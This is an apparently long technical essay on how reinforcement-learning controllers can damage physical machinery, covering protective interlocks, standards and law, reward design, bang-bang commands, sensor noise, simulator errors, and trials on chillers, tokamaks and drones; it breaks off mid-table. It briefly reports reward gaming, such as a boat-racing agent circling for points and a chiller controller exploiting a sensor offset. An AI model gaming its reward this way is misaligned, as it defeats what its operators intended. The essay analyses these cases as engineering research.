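A vibration trip stops a machine when a sensor on a bearing, or a probe beside the shaft, detects too much movement. It can stop a controller that drives a shaft into sideways resonance, often before much damage occurs. It is much worse at detecting twisting, because a shaft can twist back and forth while its bearings hardly move. Many systems also relax their limits while a machine starts, since the shaft may pass through a natural frequency on the way to full speed. A machine that starts 144 times a day spends more of its time under these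 relaxed limits. A slow rise in vibration often means a part is already damaged, as it did with the generator shaft at the Dresden nuclear plant.

Thermal protection is the best answer to the claim that interlocks look only at the present. A motor protection relay measures the current and keeps a running estimate of the heat in the windings. A simple version is

dθ/dt = (I² − θ) / τ

where θ is the estimated heating, I is the current as a multiple of the highest the motor can carry indefinitely, and τ is the time the motor takes to warm up or cool down. The relay trips when θ reaches 1. If the relay measures the effective current and not the average, it would stop the controller from the previous section that kept switching a motor between +10 and −10 amperes.

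The invented compressor would probably not trip the relay. Suppose τ is 20 minutes and each start draws a current of 6 for five seconds. The compressor then runs at 0.8 for the remainder of a five-minute run and stops for five minutes. After many cycles, θ swings between about 0.51 and 0.66, well short of a trip. If the compressor still ran half the time, it would need more than twelve starts an hour to trip the relay, which is more than the timer on Trane's chillers allows. A motor that cools three times as slowly at rest, as some do when their fans stop, would reach 0.98 at six starts an hour. How close the relay comes to tripping therefore depends on the motor, but in either case it protects the windings and does not monitor the bearings, the starter's contacts or the gears.

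A limit on starts per hour directly restricts cycling, and it comes closer than any other device to solving the problem in the invented building. How much it helps depends on how many starts it allows. Manufacturers usually set an hourly limit to give hot parts time to cool, not to make the machine last twenty years. Six starts an hour may allow enough cooling, but if the compressor had the same rating as the one in the heat-pump study, and its owner wanted it to last twenty years, it could start only about 20 times a day, which is less than once an hour. Replacing the control program removes any timer written into it, but not one in the chiller's own control panel.

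Alarms can catch problems that trips miss, because a false alarm is less disruptive than a false trip, so engineers can set alarms closer to normal running. Carrier's alert for repeated restarts is an example. But operators soon stop noticing an alert that appears every mild afternoon.

Existing protection is therefore good at stopping rapid overheating, strong sideways vibration and extreme cycling, but poor at detecting moderate cycling over several years, twisting fatigue, and the wear of valves and gears that reverse too often. The missing protection is often cheap, so the objection is correct on that point. A counter and a daily limit would have saved the compressor, but someone had to realize that the new program made them necessary.

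### What the standards and the law require

TR 5469 is guidance, so nobody has to comply with it. Its scope includes conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as in the cooling plant. It therefore covers the interlocks around a learned controller, and covers the controller itself mainly where it could affect those interlocks.

The successor is the technical specification series ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the proposal for the guidance part specified "no scope change from the original deliverable". If that plan holds, the new series will not add wear from an ordinary controller as a separate subject.

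The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), goes further because its general requirements cover every control system. It applies from 20 January 2027 to products such as chillers and industrial robots. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a self-evolving controller must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The strictest assessment procedures cover machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" only where it ensures a safety function. Neither the main definitions nor those in the annex on safety requirements explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a policy whose training ended before installation.

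Legal duties therefore do apply to a learned controller with no safety function, but they concern danger to people. The annex defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a pump shaft that could break and throw fragments might count, but a compressor that seizes in its fifth year without endangering anyone does not. European machinery law has also long required manufacturers to choose materials that can withstand fatigue and wear in the conditions they foresee, and the chiller's manufacturer may well have foreseen eight starts a day.

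An owner who later installs a new program may count as making a "substantial modification" and so take on some of a manufacturer's duties. This applies only if the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and also requires new protective measures. A shorter service life alone would not meet that test.

The EU's AI Act adds little here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms that decide which AI systems count as high-risk. According to its preamble, a system intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not fulfil a safety function. The chiller program fits that description. The definition still includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a program that wrecks compressors.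 But the lawyer would first have to show that the program had malfunctioned, even though it did what its engineers trained it to do.

The same amendment moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes most duties for high-risk systems. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself a machine under the regulation, so they will not cover most programs that only save energy.

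*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the recent official guidance that most closely matches this problem. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with eight other agencies, and the nine together represent seven countries. The guidance is voluntary and meant for owners of critical infrastructure. It counts building management systems as operational technology and covers AI whether or not it performs a safety function. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend safe operating bounds for devices and thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system. They also observe that current AI standards are written mostly for office and data systems, not for industrial equipment.

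An owner who followed CISA's advice could make starts per day one of those bounds and switch back to the old program when the learned controller exceeded it. But the owner chooses the bounds, and would have to know that starts were worth counting.

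## Why do learned controllers produce such commands?

The engineers who trained the new program for the invented building did not count starts either. They rewarded low electricity use, and frequent cycling lowered it. Leaving wear out of the reward is the simplest reason a learned controller damages a machine, but damage can occur even when the reward includes wear. Extreme commands may earn the most reward, the policy may react too strongly to sensor noise, or the real machine may differ from the simulated one or change after training.

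### A reward that leaves out wear

If two policies earn the same reward but one moves a valve a hundred times as far, training does not favor the one that moves it less.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race, so the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept crashing and catching fire, but the program lost no points for this and scored on average 20% more than human players.

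Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, measured how much effort a policy can waste in this way. They trained policies with three different goals on the cart-pole, a simulated test in which a motorized cart swings a hinged pole upright and balances it. The table covers the second half of each run, when the pole was already upright. The highest possible reward is 1, and control effort is the average size of the force the policy commanded.

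| Goal in training | Reward | Control effort |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1.000 | 1.459 |
| Balance the pole, with a bonus for low effort | 0.998 | 0.074 |
| Use as little effort as possible while keeping the average reward at 0.9 or more | 0.998 | 0.013 |

The policy trained only to balance the pole used 112 times as much effort as the one that used the least, for 0.2% more reward. It switched rapidly between large forces to the left and right, which largely cancelled out. The two controllers would have looked equally good to anyone watching only the pole.

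In another task, a simulated human figure had to stand up and stay standing. The policy trained without regard to effort used about eight times as much effort as the economical one and earned slightly less reward. In walking, however, the economical policy earned less reward (0.903 compared with 0.984), and the policy trained with a bonus for low effort used more effort than the one trained without it. Adding wear to the reward therefore does not guarantee that a policy will cause less wear. One of Ahmed and colleagues' heat-pump policies also cycled the compressor often despite the penalty on each start.

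Some of the switching on the cart-pole came from random sampling. Many policies output a mean and a spread, and the program draws each command at random from that distribution. Training needs this randomness to test whether other commands would earn more reward. Bohez and colleagues found that using the mean every time made the commands somewhat smoother.

If engineers train a policy on a real machine, its trial commands can cause damage before training ends. In *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* (2026), researchers trained a policy directly on a soft robotic trunk. They penalized rapid changes in the commands and kept the trial commands continuous because abrupt movements could have broken the trunk.

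### Commands at the limit

When the reward leaves out wear, extreme commands cost nothing. In many tasks they are also the commands that earn the most.

Suppose a command a can take any value from −1 (full force one way) to +1 (full force the other way), and the total future reward R depends on it in a straight line:

R = R₀ + σa

If σ is positive, every increase in a raises R, so the best command is +1. If σ is negative, the best command is −1. When σ passes from just above zero to just below it, the best command jumps from one limit to the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

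Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when this happens. They consider a machine whose state s, such as its position and speed, changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

Here f(s) is how the machine would move without a command, and g(s) is how strongly the command acts on it. Motors often fit this equation because acceleration is proportional to force. The goal is to make r(s) − c(a), added up over time, as large as possible, where r(s) is the reward for being in a state and c(a) is the cost of a command. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of control theory, the best command at each moment is the one that maximizes

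H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much the future reward would rise if the state shifted slightly. If commands cost nothing, a appears only in the term p·g(s)a. This is the straight line again, with σ = p·g(s). The best command therefore depends on what commands cost:

| Cost of a command | Best command |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 if σ is positive, −1 if σ is negative |
| Its size, \|a\| | 0 if σ lies between −1 and 1, otherwise the limit on the same side as σ |
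| Its square, a² | σ/2, up to the limits |

With the squared cost, σa − a² is largest at a = σ/2, so the best command changes gradually with σ. With a cost proportional to the size of the command, the best command still jumps, but "off" becomes a third position. The invented chiller behaves much like this, running hard and then stopping, although a real chiller's electricity use is not exactly proportional to the cooling it delivers.

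Extreme commands don't necessarily cause damage. The fastest way to move a trolley from one stop to the next is to accelerate fully and then brake fully, switching only once. Problems arise when the machine has to hold a position. σ then stays near zero, so every small deviation changes its sign and makes the command jump. In theory, the command could jump infinitely often in a finite time, which is called chattering. With a digital controller, it can jump at most once each time a new command is issued.

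Seyde and colleagues also tested whether policies can work without the values between the limits. In simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing, they allowed each actuator only its two extreme commands. With four different training algorithms, these two-valued policies generally earned about as much reward as ordinary ones. The ordinary policies also often produced extreme commands, particularly for a walking figure and a running four-legged robot. When the researchers trained a two-valued policy to copy an ordinary one, it did well in every task except the one with a humanoid figure.

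The cart-pole was a partial exception because its standard reward discourages large commands. The ordinary policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it, roughly as expected from the squared penalty in the table.

All of these tests took place in simulation, where nothing wears out. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the simulated robots' own dynamics smoothed out the jumps. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, found that this smoothing is not always enough. On a simulated robot arm whose commands set speeds instead of accelerations, policies did poorly with only the two extreme commands and did well once training added values in between.

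More recent results suggest that extreme commands also depend on how engineers train the policy. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two training methods on simulated robots and measures the share of commands that exceed 95% of the limit. For a humanoid in a maze, the share was 0.7% with one method and 92.3% with the other. The task was the same, so most of the difference must come from the training.

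Many policies end in a function called tanh, which can contribute to such commands. It squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and its curve is steep in the middle and almost flat near the ends. Training adjusts a policy according to how much a small change would alter its commands. At the flat ends a small change alters almost nothing, so if large early adjustments push a policy there, it tends to stay. According to *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025), such a policy responds to small tracking errors with aggressive commands, which increases oscillation.

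More extreme commands do not always earn more reward. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) describes a task in which the best policy is bang-bang, meaning that it switches between the command limits. A standard algorithm already produced a policy with about 5% of its commands above 97% of the limit. A modified algorithm that pushed commands harder towards the limits earned less reward, because the difficult part of the task was switching at the right moment.

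### Sensor noise

A policy can also keep an actuator moving when nothing in the plant is changing. In an invented example, a controller opens a cooling valve by 20% of its full travel for each °C that the water is too warm. The water temperature is steady, but the thermometer's readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. Each reading's error is independent of the last, and the controller sends 50 commands a second.

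The noise gives the commands a standard deviation of 20% × 0.05 = 1% of the stroke. The difference between two successive commands has a standard deviation √2 times as large. For normally distributed noise, the average size of that difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the command changes on average by

1% × √2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.13%

of the stroke at each step. The controller sends 4.32 million commands a day, so the changes add up to about 49,000 full strokes. The command also changes direction at two steps out of three, or about 2.9 million times a day.

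No ordinary valve could follow these commands fully. A valve that takes ten seconds to open can move only 10% of its stroke in a second, while the commands require 56%. It would make only part of the movement, but its motor would still be told to reverse repeatedly.

The travel is proportional to the policy's gain, so a gain of 2% per degree would reduce it to about 4,900 strokes a day. Averaging 50 readings and sending one command a second would reduce it to about 138, but the valve would react later to a real change. The worst case is a bang-bang policy, which commands the valve either fully open or fully closed. If the temperature sits exactly at the switching point, noise determines the command at every step, and the commands add up to about 2.16 million full strokes a day.

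Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for how fast a command can change:

|da/dt| ≤ |J ds/dt| + |J| |dε/dt|

J is the steepness of the policy, meaning how much its commands change for a given change in its readings. s is the state of the machine, and ε is the sensor noise. The ds/dt term comes from real changes in the machine's state, and the dε/dt term comes from noise. In the valve example the temperature is steady, so only the noise term remains. But a steep policy can cause oscillation even with perfect sensors if its corrections come late, as with the twisting generator shafts described earlier.

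Training often produces policies whose commands change sharply when their input changes slightly, because reacting quickly to errors tends to earn more reward and this sensitivity has no drawback in a simulator without sensor noise. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute high-frequency oscillation to policies that are too sensitive to small changes in the state. They cite other research for the claim that such oscillation can greatly shorten component life. Engineers can train policies to be less sensitive. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, report that smoother control cut a real drone's power consumption by almost 80%.

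### Errors in the simulator

No simulator copies a machine exactly, and training favours whatever earns reward in the simulator. A policy may therefore learn to rely on simulated behaviour that the real machine does not show.

In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) describe a racing drone controller that members of their research group had trained in a simulator. Its commands to the motors were smooth in the simulator, but on the real drone they oscillated, with a peak at about 330 cycles a second. The drone drew an average of 22.87 amperes, compared with 8.07 under a conventional PID controller. The motors overheated, so the researchers limited the test flights to avoid destroying them.

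The reward penalized the largest change in any motor's command from one step to the next, and the smooth commands in the simulator suggest that the penalty worked there. But the commands were not smooth on the real drone. Of the dozens of controllers the group had trained this way, only one could fly it controllably at all.

Mysore and colleagues replayed motor commands from real flights in the simulator to measure its error. After three milliseconds, the simulated drone's rotation rate differed from the real one's by about 3 degrees a second, and the gap grew with time. They then trained new controllers with a different reward, more realistic practice manoeuvres and more information about the drone's state. All of them could fly the real drone, drawing only 5.86 amperes on average.

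But the researchers had to stop training early. Controllers trained for longer did better in the simulator and often worse on the drone, and preliminary tests suggested that their motor commands became noisier. Longer training would have these effects if it fitted the policy to the simulator's errors. These results are the study's best evidence that training exploits such errors, but the researchers did not publish them because the data were incomplete. The older controller's oscillation is harder to interpret, because the policy may have exploited an error in the simulator or may simply have been too steep for a real drone with noisier sensors and slower motors.

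Training can also produce a movement that works in the simulator but is unsafe in reality. *UMI on Legs* (2024) describes a legged robot with an arm, whose controller learned in simulation to twist the legs so the robot could reach its target more precisely with less movement. The researchers considered this unsafe on the real robot and added a reward for a balanced posture.

It is less certain how often policies trained in simulation produce damaging commands on real hardware. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) says that such policies often produce high-frequency motor signals, which can lead to overheating and mechanical failure. But it offers this as a reason for encouraging smooth control in its own training method, not as a result.

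### A machine that changes

Even if a policy suits its machine at first, the machine may change. Filters clog, valves begin to stick, and technicians replace pumps.

Engineers had a related problem in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which keep updating their model of the plant while they run it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such a controller could work well for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then become stable again, which engineers called "bursting".

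A simple model shows how it can happen. Suppose the flow y through a pipe depends on the valve opening u:

y = bu + d

The true values are b = 2 and d = 0, and the valve stays at 5, so the flow is 10. The controller estimates b and d from its measurements. As long as the valve does not move, b = 1 and d = 5 fit the data just as well, because they also give a flow of 10. Small measurement errors can therefore shift the estimate of b further from 2, and no measurement corrects it.

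When the flow is wrong by an amount e, the controller moves the valve by e/b̂, where b̂ is its estimate of b. This leaves an error of

e(1 − b/b̂)

If b̂ is 2, the error disappears in one step. If b̂ has drifted down to 1, the new error is as large as the old one but in the opposite direction, so the flow oscillates. Below 1 the oscillation grows, by 22% per step at 0.9. But the valve is now moving over a wide range, so the measurements again show how the flow responds to it. The estimate returns to 2, the oscillation stops, and the drift can begin again.

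A policy trained only before installation cannot burst in this way because it no longer updates. It can still oscillate if the plant changes. Suppose a policy has learned the right correction for b = 2, and a technician then fits a valve that more than doubles b. Each correction now overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the oscillation does not end by itself because the policy never adjusts to the new valve.

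A policy that engineers keep retraining on the plant's own records is closer to an adaptive controller. When the plant runs more steadily, its records contain less information about how it responds to large changes, so the retrained policy could drift in a similar way. However, Williams and Yampolskiy present bursting as a historical example of the risks of complexity, and their account is not evidence that it happens in trained policies.

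### Badly tuned conventional controllers

A control engineer might object that this problem is not unique to learning, since badly tuned conventional controllers also hunt and wear out valves. The valve example supports the objection, because a simple conventional controller with a gain of 20% per degree would send the same commands and require the same 49,000 strokes a day. The derivative part of a PID controller can make the problem worse because it reacts to the difference between successive readings, which in this example is only noise.

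The conventional parts of a learning system also affect wear. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick. The researchers retuned the motors' PID controller and added a rule that cuts a motor's torque for a millisecond when its current gets too high. After that, the robot ran for weeks without signs of significant wear.

The drone tests show that a learned controller does not have to be harder on the motors than a PID controller. The older learned controller drew nearly three times as much current as the PID controller, but the newer ones drew about 27% less than the PID controller on average, sent smoother commands and followed the pilot's instructions more closely. Mysore and colleagues had tuned the PID controller with the Ziegler–Nichols method, which often gives rather aggressive control, so a gentler tuning might have narrowed the gap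 between it and the newer controllers.

Damage from a learned controller can be harder to notice than damage from a conventional one. When a badly tuned conventional controller oscillates, the temperature or flow often swings too, and operators look for the cause. On the cart-pole, the policy that wasted the most effort also balanced the pole best, so its performance gave no reason to look further.

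It is also harder to see how strongly a learned controller will react, because a trained policy can be steeper in some states than in others. A policy could pass every test in hot weather and still make the valve flutter on a mild day.

Some of these problems may be less severe in robot policies built on large pretrained models, though this is an inference from their training, not from measured wear. These policies usually start from a model trained on images and text, then learn movements mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. People who steer a robot by hand rarely throw its joints from one limit to the other, so imitation should discourage bang-bang control, but it does not remove sensor noise or stop the robot from ageing. Many of these policies also output commands in short sequences, and the robot can jerk where one sequence meets the next. If engineers then use reinforcement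 learning to make the robot faster or more reliable, they again need a reward that accounts for wear.

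## What has been seen on real equipment?

Much of the evidence about damaging commands comes from simulators, but engineers have also let learned controllers run real cooling plants, fusion experiments, drones and robots. In some of these trials, the controllers issued unwanted commands. In others, the engineers ruled such commands out beforehand, or worried about them but never saw them. The teams at the cooling plants and fusion experiments report no worn or broken equipment, but their trials were too short to reveal much wear.

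### Two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, tested their controller at two sites. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's conventional program ran the plant on alternate days. The team discarded the two hours after each changeover, so that one program's decisions would not affect the other's result. They sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two programs only within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group. For example, if 60% of the hours were mild with a saving of 15%, and 40% were hot with a saving of 5%, the overall saving would be

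0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%

The real savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had tuned Trane's program before the tests, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. At one site they also compared how often each program kept the plant's measurements within the agreed limits, and the two did about equally well.

The learned controller saved the most in cool weather, when the buildings needed little cooling. In the invented building, the new program also cycled its compressor in mild weather. The engineers had prevented the real controller from doing this by setting the two-hour limit on switching chillers. They also did not let it choose the order in which the chillers started. The plant had to share running time, and therefore wear, among its chillers over several weeks, and the controller would have had to predict that far ahead.

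The controller still found strategies that the conventional program did not use. For example, the conventional program kept a fixed target temperature for the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, while the learned controller usually set a lower one. The towers then used more power, but the chillers used less because they could release their heat into colder water, and the plant's total consumption fell.

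This strategy moves work from the compressors to the tower fans, so the compressors may last longer and the fans may wear out sooner. Many chillers also need their condenser water to stay above a minimum temperature, or oil and refrigerant may not circulate properly. Luo and colleagues measured energy and comfort, not wear, so their results do not show whether the strategy was better or worse for the equipment overall.

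Another strategy relied on a difference between two sensors' readings. At times, the controller's goal was to keep the water supplied to the buildings as warm as the rules allowed, which was 45 °F (about 7 °C) on a shared sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the shared one, so setting the chiller to 45 °F produced water that the shared sensor measured at 43 °F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F instead, and the shared sensor read 45 °F.

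This was sensible as long as the shared sensor was accurate. If it read 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F, and a check that used the same sensor would not detect the error. The correction would also immediately become wrong if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the shared one, because a request for 47 °F would then produce water that both sensors read as 47 °F. Luo and colleagues saw readings jump after a recalibration. They retrained their model every day, but one day's records added little to the thousands of data points already collected, so the model might have taken some time to adjust.

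About 5% of the controller's 288 daily commands, or roughly 14, were deliberate experiments. It chose them from commands that its model predicted would respect the limits, favoring those that looked promising but uncertain. Such experiments help training, but on a real plant each one also moves equipment.

The conventional program was in charge by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's commands. Control returned to the conventional program if a constraint was seriously breached or if the learned controller produced no command, either because of a software bug or because contradictory constraints left no permitted command. After staff had switched the learned controller off by hand, Trane had to switch it back on by hand. The safeguards did operate during the trials, since the team discovered some faulty sensor data only after noticing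 that the plant had rejected the controller. But a controller that wore out a fan while obeying every constraint would not have triggered any of the automatic safeguards.

The trials were very unlikely to reveal compressor wear. A chiller limited to one start every two hours can start at most 12 times a day, or 540 times in the roughly 45 days that the learned controller ran each site. That is less than 0.4% of the 150,000 starts that the compressor in the heat-pump study was rated for. The two programs also shared chillers, so even if a compressor had failed, it would have been hard to tell which program had worn it out.

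### Unwanted forces in a fusion experiment

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, has a vessel 1.5 metres high and 19 separately controlled coil circuits. An experiment, called a discharge, lasts one or two seconds.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and ran them on the TCV tokamak without further adjustment. A conventional controller started each plasma, and the learned policy took over at a set time. The policy read magnetic fields and coil currents and sent a voltage command to every coil 10,000 times a second. In a test lasting about 0.9 seconds, the typical error was under 0.5% for the current flowing through the plasma and 0.75 cm for the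 plasma's outline.

Two of the 19 circuits supply the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma's current much as one winding of a transformer drives a current in another. TCV's conventional controller reserves the average current in these coils for driving the plasma's current, according to *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm in the TCV* (Frattolillo, Mele and colleagues, 2025). The controller uses combinations of the other coils to control the plasma's position.

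The learned policy did not have to keep to this division. Unless the reward favoured similar currents in the two ohmic coils, the policy tended to use a set of shaping coils in place of one of them. This worked for the plasma, but it put electromagnetic forces on the structure of the machine. For later discharges, Degrave and colleagues therefore added a reward for keeping the two ohmic currents close together. Probably for the same reason, they also gave the policy the difference between the two currents as a separate measurement, although it could have calculated this from the individual readings.

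A simplified example shows why a limit on each coil may not prevent such forces. Suppose two coils pull on a support from opposite sides, and each pull is proportional to the coil's current. The net force is

F = k(I₁ − I₂)

where k is a constant. If both coils carry 8 kiloamperes (kA), the pulls cancel. If one carries 8 kA and the other carries none, the support feels a force of 8k, even though both currents are within a limit of 10 kA. The real forces in a tokamak are more complicated, but there too the load on the structure depends on the combination of currents.

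This is the closest match to the invented chiller on a real machine. The plasma behaved as the engineers wanted and no component had failed, but the commands loaded the machine in a way they did not want. The old controller had avoided this through a rule that, like the cooling plant's minimum-cycle timer, disappeared when the learned policy took over. Its designers may have divided up the coils for simplicity rather than to limit forces, but removing the division had the same effect either way. Degrave and colleagues do not report the size of the forces or any damage, or discuss whether TCV's protective systems would have responded.

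An interlock can monitor a combination of currents if engineers know which combination matters. At DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, the safe operating limits depend on a force proportional to the product of the currents in two sets of coils. Engineers used to set a fixed limit for each current before every discharge. Broesch, Scoville and colleagues (1998), in *Real-time protection of the ohmic heating coil force limits in DIII-D*, describe protection that works during the discharge instead. If the coils could withstand a product of 100 units, two fixed limits of 10 would be safe but unnecessarily strict, because one current could safely rise to 20 while the other was at 5. This protection suits a force engineers had already identified, whereas the learned policy at TCV created a load that its reward had not taken into account.

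### Power supplies that stuck

TCV's power supplies can also get stuck and deliver no current for some time if the controller requests too little voltage when the current in a coil has to change direction. This can make control less accurate or even unstable. Degrave and colleagues saw currents stick at zero on the real machine, and the behaviour was hard to reproduce in the simulator.

They changed the reward to penalize coil currents near zero. A current still had to pass through zero to change direction, but crossing quickly now reduced the penalty. After training, the policy commanded a high voltage at each crossing, which kept the coils from sticking.

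Degrave and colleagues observed the unwanted behaviour and then removed it through training. The original problem was a fault in how the power supplies responded to small commands, not damage from the policy. But the solution made some commands larger, and its effect on the supplies' working life would depend on how often the currents crossed zero and how much voltage the policy requested. The team judged the change by whether the coils stuck, not by its effect on the supplies' working life.

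Degrave and colleagues argue that a reward should specify as little as possible, so that training can find its own solution. In one test that supports this, a policy rewarded only for maintaining the plasma's position and current made the plasma rounder, which made the task easier by removing a tendency to drift up or down. The same freedom allowed the policy to put unwanted forces on the machine. In both cases, the engineers learned what the policy would do only after training it.

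Degrave and colleagues guarded against some dangers. If a coil current exceeded its limit during training, the simulation stopped and the policy received a large penalty. On TCV, the real machine, the policy always used the mean of its possible commands, so the machine did not receive the random commands that training needs. The researchers still warn that their policies may not avoid every disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can put heavy loads on the vessel. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

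### Later tokamak tests

A disruption did occur in later tests on TCV. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained a policy to bring together two X-points, places where magnetic field lines appear to cross when the plasma is drawn in cross-section. They used a stricter reward to make the policy more accurate. On the real machine, the typical error in the position of the X-points was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment. But the plasma began to oscillate up and down by increasing amounts, and it disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over.

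Tracey and colleagues report no damage from this disruption. The plasma was gone in about half a second and the failure of control was obvious, unlike hidden wear, which could go on for years.

They also worried that their way of speeding up training could teach a policy to make large swings in the coil currents, which might cause problems that their simulator did not model. They divided long simulated discharges into shorter pieces and trained on the pieces at the same time. Each piece began with freshly calculated coil currents, so a policy could increase a current steeply near the end of one piece without affecting the next. It might also learn to make large swings to smooth over the gaps between pieces. They included full-length discharges in the training too, and they saw no such swings in simulation and no noticeable side effects of the method in a discharge on TCV.

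In another of their results, an improvement in simulation did not carry over to real equipment. A stricter reward for the plasma's outline reduced the typical error in simulation from 0.350 to 0.178 cm, but on TCV the error was 0.863 cm with the stricter reward and 0.698 cm without it. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so chance may explain the difference. The team suspects that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that this affected the policy trained with the stricter reward more.

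Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning policies to control 18 shaping coils on DIII-D, with commands sent 4,000 times a second. The team usually tested the policies at the end of discharges that served other research. The reward depended on the plasma's outline and the positions of its centre and X-point. It included no penalty for large coil currents, rapid changes in the commands or forces on the machine.

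In one discharge, a policy controlled the plasma for three seconds. It kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the vessel wall. The heating was stronger than in the discharge the team had based the training on, which raised the plasma pressure. The policy also produced about 15% less total coil current, so the magnetic field held the plasma in less strongly.

The policy controlled the plasma's outline badly in conditions that differed from its training. This was unwanted behaviour on a real machine, but it was not a side effect of an incomplete reward, because the reward included the outline. If the plasma had touched the wall, it could have overheated or eroded the surface, but Subbotin and colleagues report no such damage. They then trained new policies with a better treatment of pressure. These kept the outline within about 1.5 cm of its target and the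 centre within about 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the centre or the X-point.

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) also describes this kind of control, for a tokamak in China. The researchers trained the policies in a model built entirely from data. Such a model might reproduce a quirk like TCV's sticking power supplies without anyone writing equations for it, but only if the quirk appeared in the data.

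### Drones and robots

The strongest evidence of a learned controller straining real hardware comes from the racing drone described earlier, whose motors overheated under oscillating commands. If the current in the windings rose in the same proportion as the drone's total current, from 8.07 amperes under a PID controller to 22.87, they produced about

(22.87 / 8.07)² ≈ 8

times as much heat. The commands were legal and no part had failed beforehand, but the damage would have taken minutes, not years, and the researchers noticed the overheating in time to keep the flights short.

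The team's newer policies drew less current than the PID controller and are the best evidence that a learned controller can be gentler than a conventional one. By the same rough calculation, the windings produced about half as much heat as under the PID controller. But the researchers did not run the motors until they failed, so the study does not show how much longer they would have lasted.

Similar caution applies to the joystick robot that ran for weeks without significant wear. It shows that a learned policy need not wear out hardware quickly, but the lack of wear may be due to changes in the robot's conventional motor control rather than to the learning.

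The researchers who worked on the soft robotic trunk and the legged robot with an arm took the danger of harmful movements seriously and guarded against it. Because they avoided it, their work provides little evidence of how often such policies break real robots.

Videos of humanoid robots thrashing their arms and legs are also difficult to interpret. A technician might start a walking policy while the robot is hanging from a hoist, even though engineers trained the policy only with the robot's feet on the ground. The policy's usual balance corrections have no useful effect when the legs meet no resistance, so it may make larger and larger movements, which could break a gear or injure somebody nearby. But a loose position sensor or a wrongly connected motor could cause the same thrashing. Viewers can't tell whether the policy, the hardware or the technician was at fault unless the maker or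 operator explains what happened.

### Why damage could go unreported

When Luo and colleagues published their results in 2022, most research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling had used only simulation. The exceptions they name include tests in a single room of an office building, on one floor of another, and on the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. Few learned controllers had run real equipment, so there were few opportunities for machines to wear out under their control.

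The trials were also short when measured by the number of commands, even though some lasted months and others seconds:

| Trial | Time between commands | Time under learned control | Approximate number of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant, one site | 5 minutes | about 45 days | 13,000 |
| TCV, one discharge | 0.1 milliseconds | about 0.9 seconds | 9,000 |
| DIII-D, one discharge | 0.25 milliseconds | 3 seconds | 12,000 |

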